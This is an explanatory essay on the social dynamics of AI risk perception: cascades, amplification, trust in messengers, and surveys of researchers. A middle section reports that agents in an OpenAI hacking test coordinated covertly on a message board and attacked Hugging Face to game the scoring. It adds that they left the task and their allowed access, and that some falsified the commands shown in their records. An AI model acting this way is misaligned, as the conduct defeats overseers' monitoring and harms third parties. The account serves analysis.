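Carol goes third. If Ann and Bob disagreed, their answers cancel out and she follows her own impression, as Ann did. But suppose they both said that AI is harmless, while her own impression is that it is dangerous. Bob may have tossed a coin, so his answer counts for less than Ann's, but together their answers still outweigh Carol's impression. She calculates a 57 percent chance that they are right, so she says "harmless" too. She would have said this whatever her own impression was, so her answer gives the people after her no new information, and they all say "harmless" as well. Hundreds of people may then agree based on only one or two impressions.

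The chance that Ann and Bob both say "dangerous", which is correct, is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595,

and the chance that they both say "harmless" is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195.

Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. The group therefore ends up right in 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75 percent, of cases, and wrong in 25 percent. A majority vote based on the private impressions of just 11 people would have been right 92 percent of the time. If AI is actually harmless, the calculation is the same, and everybody ends up afraid of it one time in four.

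Letting an expert speak first can even make a group less accurate. If Ann is known to be right 71 percent of the time and everyone else 70, Bob will defer to her, and so will all the others. The group is then right only 71 percent of the time, less often than if Ann were also right 70 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones. A company's safety team could do the same when it discusses whether to release a model.

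Asking for degrees of belief also helps. If Bob had said "55 percent" instead of "dangerous", Carol could have worked out much more of what he knew. Cascades form most easily when people can give only a few answers, such as safe or unsafe.

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a small amount of new public information can end it. Conformity that depends on punishing people who disagree is more stable. With so little evidence behind each cascade, separate groups can also settle on different answers by chance. In an experiment that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, researchers set up several independent online markets for the same songs and let people see what others had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market was a poor predictor of its popularity in another. Similar cascades could contribute to differences between countries in how people feel about AI, although their economies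 and politics differ too.

The evidence for cascades comes mainly from laboratory games, consumer choices and finance, not from opinions about AI. People in the laboratory also copy less than the model predicts. Georg Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that most participants stuck with their own information when they would have done better to follow the others. Doing so leads to a worse choice for the individual but helps everyone who chooses later, because it reveals what that person privately knew.

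Cascades can also involve reputation. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how informational and reputational cascades can combine with the availability heuristic. After a striking event, people start to talk about a danger. Others become worried because so many people seem to be, and still others say they are worried because silence would look bad. This talk makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely, and people talk about it even more.

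Activists, companies and officials who understand this can try to start such a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs. Environmental groups, for example, publicise disasters when they want stricter rules, and businesses publicise enormous damages awards when they want to limit lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein think that in their main examples, including the 1989 alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, people were far more afraid than the evidence justified.

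Those examples can't show that cascades usually exaggerate risks, because Kuran and Sunstein chose them to illustrate harmful cascades. They also say that campaigns can do good by overcoming "public torpor" about a long-ignored problem. A cascade can also stay within a small group. A person who sounds alarmed may gain respect at a meeting of AI safety researchers but would lose some at a meeting of data-centre investors. Each group could then mistake the repetition of its own opinion for evidence.

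### Institutions and loyalties

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why dangers that experts consider minor often cause great public concern and large economic effects. It proposes that scientists, journalists, campaigners and government agencies select, interpret and pass on information about an event, and that each can make the danger seem larger or smaller than the event itself would suggest. People then change what they buy, whom they sue or which laws they support, and those reactions become news too.

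The Three Mile Island accident caused little direct harm to health but hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Warning signs can also fail to spread, as when an AI company treats a near miss as a routine bug and never mentions it outside the company.

The framework is useful as a list of places to look, but it is hard to prove wrong because it can account for either result. If people are more afraid than the experts, the danger has been amplified, and if they are less afraid, it has been attenuated. To test the framework, a researcher would have to predict which would happen. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so there is no agreed level from which to measure amplification.

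The influence of the media may also be weaker than the framework suggests. Anders af Wåhlberg and Lennart Sjöberg reviewed the research in 2000 and concluded that news coverage affects people's view of the risk to society more than their view of the risk to themselves. More Americans call AI bad for society than bad for them personally, which fits this pattern. But news coverage may not be the reason, since people could have good experiences with a chatbot and still have reasonable fears about AI's wider effects.

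Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, emphasizes group loyalty. In his theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept or reject evidence about a danger according to the values of the group they identify with. For instance, someone who believes strongly in free markets may resist evidence that an industry is dangerous because accepting it would support the case for regulation.

Nanotechnology is probably Kahan's most relevant case, because it was as unfamiliar in the 2000s as AI was later. In a 2009 experiment, he and his colleagues found that Americans with different values had similar opinions of nanotechnology when they were told nothing about it. After reading the same balanced information, people with more individualistic and hierarchical values became more favourable, and people with more egalitarian and communal values became more worried. If AI followed this pattern, explaining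 the risks to everyone would divide people.

Some of Kahan's other results have held up less well. He had reported that people who are good with numbers are more biased when interpreting data about a political dispute, because they use their skill to defend their side. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment and did not find this stronger bias.

AI has also fit the theory poorly. In 2025, after more than two years of heavy news coverage, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about it. One reason may be that people on both sides can find reasons to welcome or fear AI. A conservative can see it as a triumph of American business or as a threat to human dignity, and a progressive can see it as a medical breakthrough or as a way to replace workers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* examines whether ideology helps predict a person's combination of hopes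 and fears about AI, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether ideology caused the fears.

The wider gap between the parties in late 2026 may mean that AI is becoming a partisan issue. Grace described how this could happen, using the example of a smoky room. The first people to leave risk embarrassment, but once enough have left, they begin to support each other and look down on those who stayed. People can then conform by being either afraid or calm, depending on whom they want to please.

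Sunstein's *Precautions against What?* (2005) offers an explanation of group differences that relies less on values. People everywhere judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), but different groups have different examples in mind. Cascades then spread these examples within each group, and discussion among like-minded people makes their views more extreme. A researcher could test this explanation against Kahan's by giving people with opposed values the same vivid example of an AI failure. Their fears should move closer together if Sunstein is right, and may move further apart if Kahan is right.

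### Too much fear or too little

None of these mechanisms favours fear in itself.

| Mechanism | How it can cause too much fear | How it can cause too little | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread and availability | A vivid film scene outweighs a low probability | A disaster without precedent brings no example to mind | Surveys have measured worries about AI; the experiments on probability concern other dangers |
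| Pluralistic ignorance | Doubters keep quiet among alarmed colleagues | Worried people keep quiet among calm ones | Carried over from smoke and climate policy |
| Thresholds | A few loud people bring in many who are only mildly worried | One gap stops a protest that most would join | Carried over, and mostly mathematical |
| Information cascades | The first people to speak are wrongly alarmed | The first people to speak are wrongly reassured | Carried over from laboratory games, shopping and finance |
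| Social amplification | Coverage and lawsuits magnify a small incident | A company or agency lets a serious warning drop | Mostly carried over; AI polls fit one part of it |
| Cultural cognition | A group treats fear of AI as a sign of loyalty | A group rejects the fear because its opponents hold it | Surveys link views of AI to party and ideology, without showing cause |

People who think the danger is exaggerated often attribute other people's fear to panic, and people who think it is real often attribute other people's calm to denial. The table supports both explanations, but neither shows whether AI is dangerous. In the cascade above, most people only repeated what they had heard, yet they were right three times out of four. To find out whether they are right in a particular case, someone has to check the evidence that Ann and Bob started from.

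## Which warnings and incidents change minds: events, messengers and party

People tend to hear about AI risk when something goes wrong, or when someone they are likely to believe sounds worried. Both happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and in September, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic made international news.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

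The agents could discuss them because they had found a way to leave notes in a software store they all used. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They found that one agent had become a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Other agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own results, because the group could learn from the outcome.

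About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test's scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined it, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some also learned to make the record of their work show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, which is a problem for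 any company that supervises its agents by reading such records.

The three researchers spent only six days investigating at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and needed AI agents to sort through the transcripts. Those agents sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes. OpenAI didn't pay the researchers, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

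### How the story came out

The public learned about the attack in pieces over six weeks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but didn't say whose it was. Four days later, Axios's *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. A reader could easily have assumed that criminals were behind it.

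On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in, and it said so publicly the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that two AI models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face to cheat. OpenAI and the outside investigators did not give the figure of 1,200 agents until they published their reports on 26 August. The later number is much more alarming, but both are correct, because a company can run many agents on one model.

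The August reports also revealed a missed warning. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant.

People drew different lessons from the same attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said it proved that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety, and called for broad access to AI for defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said it would pace capabilities when its safeguards needed to catch up. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators agreed that it was a major warning shot and added that it might be the last.

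A disclosure by Anthropic made the attack harder to dismiss as one company's mistake. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic disclosed days after OpenAI's announcement that three versions of Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

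On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

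*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the researcher's argument as more specific than the headlines. He thought that the safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure on it, that researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. He wrote that preventing a race might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He revealed no secrets and didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule.

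Five days later, Coxon's posts had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's similar announcement on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that the world was in peril, had about 1 million in its first two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so far fewer than 169 million people will have read Coxon's posts, but the difference in scale is real.

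The reaction over the following days was unusually broad:

- On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also backed the warning.
- On the same day Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).
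- Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty.
- On 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. in Washington. Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it by 7 p.m., according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Many people who replied to Coxon in agreement worked at AI companies. Zeteo asked what had taken them so long. They may have been waiting for someone else to go first, as in Granovetter's model.

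### What each event can take credit for

The executives called for slower development four days after Coxon's posts, but the posts may not have prompted the call. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but the reasons he gave in his essay were self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). OpenAI had already slowed some of its frontier work by late August.

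Coxon more likely affected the timing and the politics. By the time Amodei published, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Avoiding such a crackdown is a plausible motive for four rivals to agree within nine hours, though none of them gave it as a reason.

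There is better evidence that the attack changed executives' minds, because they cited it themselves. But it can't have prompted Anthropic's first call for a slowdown, which came a month earlier.

It probably also helped Coxon's warning spread. Forlini (2026) points out in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that it gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Lichtenberg stresses the backlash against data centres, which turned into majority opposition in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. Sharma's and Coxon's warnings were similar, so the hundredfold difference in views suggests that the audience had changed.

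Other factors confound the comparison. Hubinger's reply drew far more attention to Coxon's posts, and Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happen to share a post first. Only one warning has spread this far, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

Neither event moved polls of the general public much. The clearest evidence of changed minds comes from executives and legislators, who also had their own reasons to speak up once everyone else was doing so.

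### Why people believe some messengers

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across several topics, the trusted sources produced a net change of opinion in about 23 percent of cases and the distrusted ones in about 7 percent. A month later the gap had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument but forgot who made it.

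Trust depends partly on expertise and partly on whether the speaker has something to gain. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster and colleagues found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for more powerful courts, against his own interest, and unpersuasive when he argued for weaker ones.

A calculation shows why cost matters so much. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is as dangerous as a warning claims. A company that benefits from sounding alarmed would issue the warning 80 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing it should raise the listener's estimate only to

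0.2 · 0.8 / (0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.6) = 25 percent.

An employee who has to give up a career to issue the warning will do so less often, say 20 percent of the time if the warning is true and 2 percent if it is false. Hearing the warning from that employee should raise the estimated probability that it is true to 71 percent.

This works only if the listener had picked the employee in advance, and nobody had picked Coxon. If 2 percent of a company's 3,000 employees would resign with a warning even when there was no danger, the public would hear 60 warnings. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when colleagues who could contradict the warning confirm it, as several of Coxon's did.

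Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them would have become his, he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI as well, so owning them gave him no obvious reason to exaggerate. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right.

His critics wanted facts. Forlini complains that he named no project to shut down and produced no documents, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. These are serious weaknesses if we treat him as a whistleblower, but his main factual claim was about what people inside the companies believe, which he witnessed directly. His claim that the companies will lose control is a forecast, and he has no more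 authority on that than other researchers in his field.

| Messenger | Expertise in AI | Independence from AI companies | Cost of giving a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing staff | High, often on one part of the work | Partial; some keep shares | Often high |
| Outside scientists | High | Usually high | Usually low |
| Chief executives | High | None | Low for words, high for actually slowing down |
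| Politicians | Usually low | Varies | High if they contradict their own party |
| Religious leaders | Usually low | High | Usually low |

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, scores well on all three. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed such fears, so listeners can't choose between them on credentials alone.

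Cruz's reaction was more informative than that of Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who already wanted to ban superintelligence. In 2025 Cruz had proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, so his warning was a surprise.

Religious leaders have authority on moral questions about AI, though not on technical ones such as whether a model will escape control. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution. A pope can tell believers in both American parties that it matters who makes the decisions about AI, which is close to Coxon's argument.

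### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that companies talk about extinction to sell their products, because a model that might end the world sounds powerful. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share sale that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Some observers saw the post as a terrible public relations mistake, and others saw it as calculated "fear marketing".

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because of the risk of misuse. The decision brought the company enormous publicity. Nine months later OpenAI released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

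A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out rivals. The best evidence for it comes from comparing a company's public statements with its private lobbying. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, and that some of its proposed changes were in the text. OpenAI could have had honest objections to particular clauses, but it was asking for strict rules in the US, where none were imminent, and looser ones in the EU, which was close to passing a law.

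David Sacks has pressed the charge hardest. The night Amodei's essay was published, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was another bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

By the end of November, both companies had announced that they had held back some training, though no new law required it. This answers Sacks on his own terms, but only partly, because the delays were short and Anthropic still wants Congress to make rules for everyone.

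Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, according to Fortune (2026). He argued that whether regulation helps big companies depends on what is in it, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. Readers can check that claim against each proposal. For example, a rule that slowed development only above a high capability threshold would burden Anthropic but not a start-up.

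The marketing theory also can't explain warnings from Hinton and other scientists with nothing to sell. And a warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it, as when smoke detector companies warn about house fires.

### The opposite charge, and the word "doomer"

Coxon accused executives of playing down the danger. He wrote that many of them choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were more concerned, Fortune (2026) reported.

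Coxon and Marks describe executives as more worried in private than in public, which is evidence against the view that the warnings are mainly marketing. They are only two witnesses, and both chose to work at a company that attracts worried people, but they have heard conversations that most of the sceptics have not.

Companies may well dramatise what future models could do while describing the failures of present ones in mild language. In July, for example, OpenAI admitted that models with advanced hacking skills had attacked somebody, and in the same announcement argued that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. That is true, but it was also convenient for OpenAI to stress it while admitting the attack.

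The word "doomer" makes the debate over AI risk harder to follow because critics apply it both to campaigners who want to ban superintelligence and to Amodei, who is building ever more powerful AI and wants to do it somewhat more slowly. According to Fortune (2025), he said the label made him very angry and cited his father's death as a reason he wants AI's benefits to arrive soon. The label also describes a person's temperament, so critics can use it without addressing whether the person is right.

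AI researchers have encouraged this with their jargon. They call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)", but they don't all mean the same catastrophe. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is for human extinction, while Amodei's 25 percent is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. Coxon himself called the word "doom" kind of silly.

### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

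Some researchers who study bias and other present harms of AI complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI and then rated how much various risks worried them. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits.

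Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in every condition. People seem able to take on a new worry without losing an existing one, at least for the duration of a survey.

This answers only part of the complaint. Hoes and Gilardi measured individual worry just after people had read a few headlines, but critics are often thinking of legislators, journalists and funders, whose time and money are limited. A senator who spends a week on superintelligence can't use that week for anything else, even if he is still worried about bias.

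Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff had earlier worked with an AI think tank to email American state legislators about AI policy, sending some a story and others expert information. The stories drew as much engagement as the expert information. That may help explain why Coxon's seven posts spread so much more widely than the long technical reports on the Hugging Face attack, and why Axios retold those reports as a story about agents that "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own".

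Both experiments took place before the events of 2026. A researcher could test whether the messenger matters for AI in particular by giving different people the same warning, attributed to a departing employee, a chief executive, a senator from each party or a pope. The public reaction to Coxon can't show this, because everyone who saw his warning also knew who wrote it.

### Trump's "hoax" and the new name for AI

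Trump called fear of AI a hoax the day after Amodei's essay appeared, seven weeks before the midterm elections. Nine days later he ordered a new name for AI, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He objected to the word "artificial", which he compared to fake news, because it made AI sound fake, according to Hindustan Times' *'Far bigger than internet': Trump doubles down on renaming AI 'superintelligence'*.

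Trump then signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever the law allows. The order's stated reason is the "limitless opportunities" these technologies create, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" in Trump's presence. Trump later wrote that the White House regarded anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" as an enemy, according to iDNES.cz's *Trump považuje za nepřítele každého, kdo nepoužívá termín superinteligence*.

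A problem's name can affect opinion about it, sometimes in only one party. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2011) asked Americans whether the planet was warming, calling this either "climate change" or "global warming". Among Republicans, 60 percent said "climate change" was real, while 44 percent said "global warming" was. The wording made almost no difference among Democrats.

Nobody can be sure whether the name "super intelligence" would reassure people or alarm them. It sounds impressive, and The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* reports that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing" that suits the companies. But researchers already use the word for AI that surpasses people at everything, which is what Coxon feared and Sanders wants to ban. A voter who hears that the government is promoting super intelligence, and that a senator wants to ban it as a threat to humanity,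 may not be reassured. The name also muddles the debate, because a ban on superintelligence in the researchers' sense would not apply to today's chatbots.

### Is AI becoming a party issue?

People often take their opinion on an unfamiliar policy from their party's leaders, and Trump is particularly influential. For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked people about a series of policies and told some of them, at random, that Trump supported the liberal position or the conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever position he was said to hold. Those who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him, which matters for a subject as unfamiliar as AI.

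COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent because it showed that even a large and visible disaster doesn't necessarily bring the parties together. In February 2020 Trump called Democrats' criticism of his response to the virus "their new hoax". By July the virus had killed well over 100,000 Americans, but only 46 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that it was a major threat to public health, compared with 85 percent of Democrats.

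The gap between the parties over AI seemed wider in the autumn of 2026 than a year before, but most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. The difference from COVID-19 may be that Republican leaders disagree among themselves. Cruz was alarmed, while Trump and Sacks were dismissive. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, moved to restrict data centres over the summer, as did Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania. Coxon's warning also reached conservatives through people they already listened to. The broadcaster Megyn Kelly covered it in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), and The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, also reported it, though it wrote of a "panic".

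Trump has sent mixed signals since September. He signed the White House Accord within about two weeks of calling the fear a hoax, and in November he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. A Republican voter who wants to agree with the president could use his words to support either calm or caution.

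## How people who build AI judge its risks

Employees of frontier AI companies see unreleased models and hear about incidents that the public learns of months later, if at all. That makes their opinion of the danger valuable. But their employers selected them, they chose to work there, and many own shares in the company. Each of these can make them more or less worried than the evidence alone would.

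### Who joins and who leaves

The average opinion in a company can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30 percent of the staff are very worried about AI, and 20 percent of them resign each year, compared with 10 percent of their colleagues. If nobody new joins, the share who are very worried falls to 23 percent in three years.

In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two whom the company had reportedly fired. Six months earlier, 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter demanding Altman's return as chief executive, but four of the eight appear not to have signed.

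Some people who leave one frontier company join another. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to focus on alignment, though he said OpenAI's leaders supported such work, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*. The departures are well documented, and they plausibly left OpenAI with a less worried staff and Anthropic with a more worried one, but no published survey measured staff opinion before and after.

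Selection also affects who enters the industry. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies and four who had left one. Some of the seven said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier companies. Researchers have little reason to join these companies if they think very powerful AI is impossible, and good reason to stay away if they expect it to kill everyone. The companies therefore probably employ many people who expect AI to be extremely powerful but think they can help it go well.

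### Shares, habit and what colleagues say

An employee paid partly in shares gains if the company grows quickly, and so has a motive to believe that growing quickly is safe. Experiments outside AI show that such a motive can bias the judgement of honest people. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the same file on a road accident, told them which side they represented and offered a bonus for predicting the judge's award accurately. Each side's predictions leaned in its own favour. The gap between the two sides' predictions was much smaller when participants read the file before learning which side they represented.

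In a closer parallel from finance, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) found that managers who worked with mortgage securities before the 2008 crash generally didn't sell their own homes in time, which suggests that they believed in the market they were helping to inflate. Owning shares plausibly affects the judgement of AI staff too, but no comparable study has tested this. Any effect is not overwhelming, since Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10 percent shortly before Anthropic's listing.

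Daily contact with a hazard can make it seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers came to accept hot gas damage to the space shuttle's seals as routine after several flights with such damage returned safely. In 1986 a seal failed and destroyed Challenger. Engineers who see models cheat on tests every week could get used to it in the same way.

But experience can also make people more worried. One former employee told Field and colleagues in an interview that people inside the companies remembered sceptics' objections from two and four years earlier and had seen them proved wrong.

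The interviews also suggest that workplaces differ in what people can comfortably say. Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions about AI that improves itself, and some said that their leaders encouraged these. One student said that people who raised the subject in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Pluralistic ignorance could therefore lead academics to underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried, and AI company staff to underestimate how many of theirs have doubts.

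### What researchers say in surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from researchers who had published AI papers. It is the latest large survey of AI researchers, published in March 2026, but its responses date from June and July 2024. Asked for their biggest worry, 11 percent named malicious use and about 3 percent named existential risk. Eighty-seven percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in 2023.

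The 3 percent depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment in separate categories. Together, these categories cover 12 percent of the answers, or less if some answers were counted in more than one.

Respondents to the late-2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) seem more fearful. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad were 5 and 10 percent, depending on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent for the question with the 5 percent median, so a minority must have given far higher numbers.

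The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can see a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for a probability at all, because a number hides how uncertain researchers are. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar medians. This suggests that the result is unlikely to come from one oddly worded question, but it doesn't show that researchers have a sound basis for any number.

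Both surveys had low response rates, about 15 percent in 2023 and 7.6 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the final sample of 4,260 was 4.3 percent of those invited. If people whose main worry is existential risk were twice as likely to respond as others, their true share would be about 1.7 percent instead of 3.4. If they were half as likely, it would be 6.6 percent, still a small minority.

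Self-selection affects probability estimates much more. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question with a median of about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts, who fell broadly into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. This may be because learning about the research makes people worried, or because worried people are more likely to read it.

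Views also differ somewhat by employer. In the 2024 survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. But that group included researchers at any business, and no representative survey of frontier-company staff appears to have been published. Anthropic surveyed employees for its February 2026 risk report, but the public couldn't see the results.

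The 25 interviews by Field and colleagues are the closest substitute. Twenty participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the researchers invited 182 people, and they found ten of the 25 through personal contacts, including a training programme for alignment researchers. This makes the interviews a poor basis for estimating how many insiders are afraid, though they are still good evidence of how insiders reason.

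### The price of speaking up

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former staff were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

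That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

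Two years later, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta openly signed the July 2026 petition on pacing (Fortune, 2026). It had become much safer for their staff to say in public that AI may need to slow down, but the petition is no evidence that criticising their own employer had become safer too.

Companies can also restrict what current staff publish. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, said it had placed increasingly tight limits on his published work. According to Fortune (2024), he added that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left later, told colleagues that his research team was becoming an "advocacy arm" for the company, according to Windows Central. OpenAI's chief strategy officer rejected the criticism in an internal memo.

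### The dismissals of October 2026

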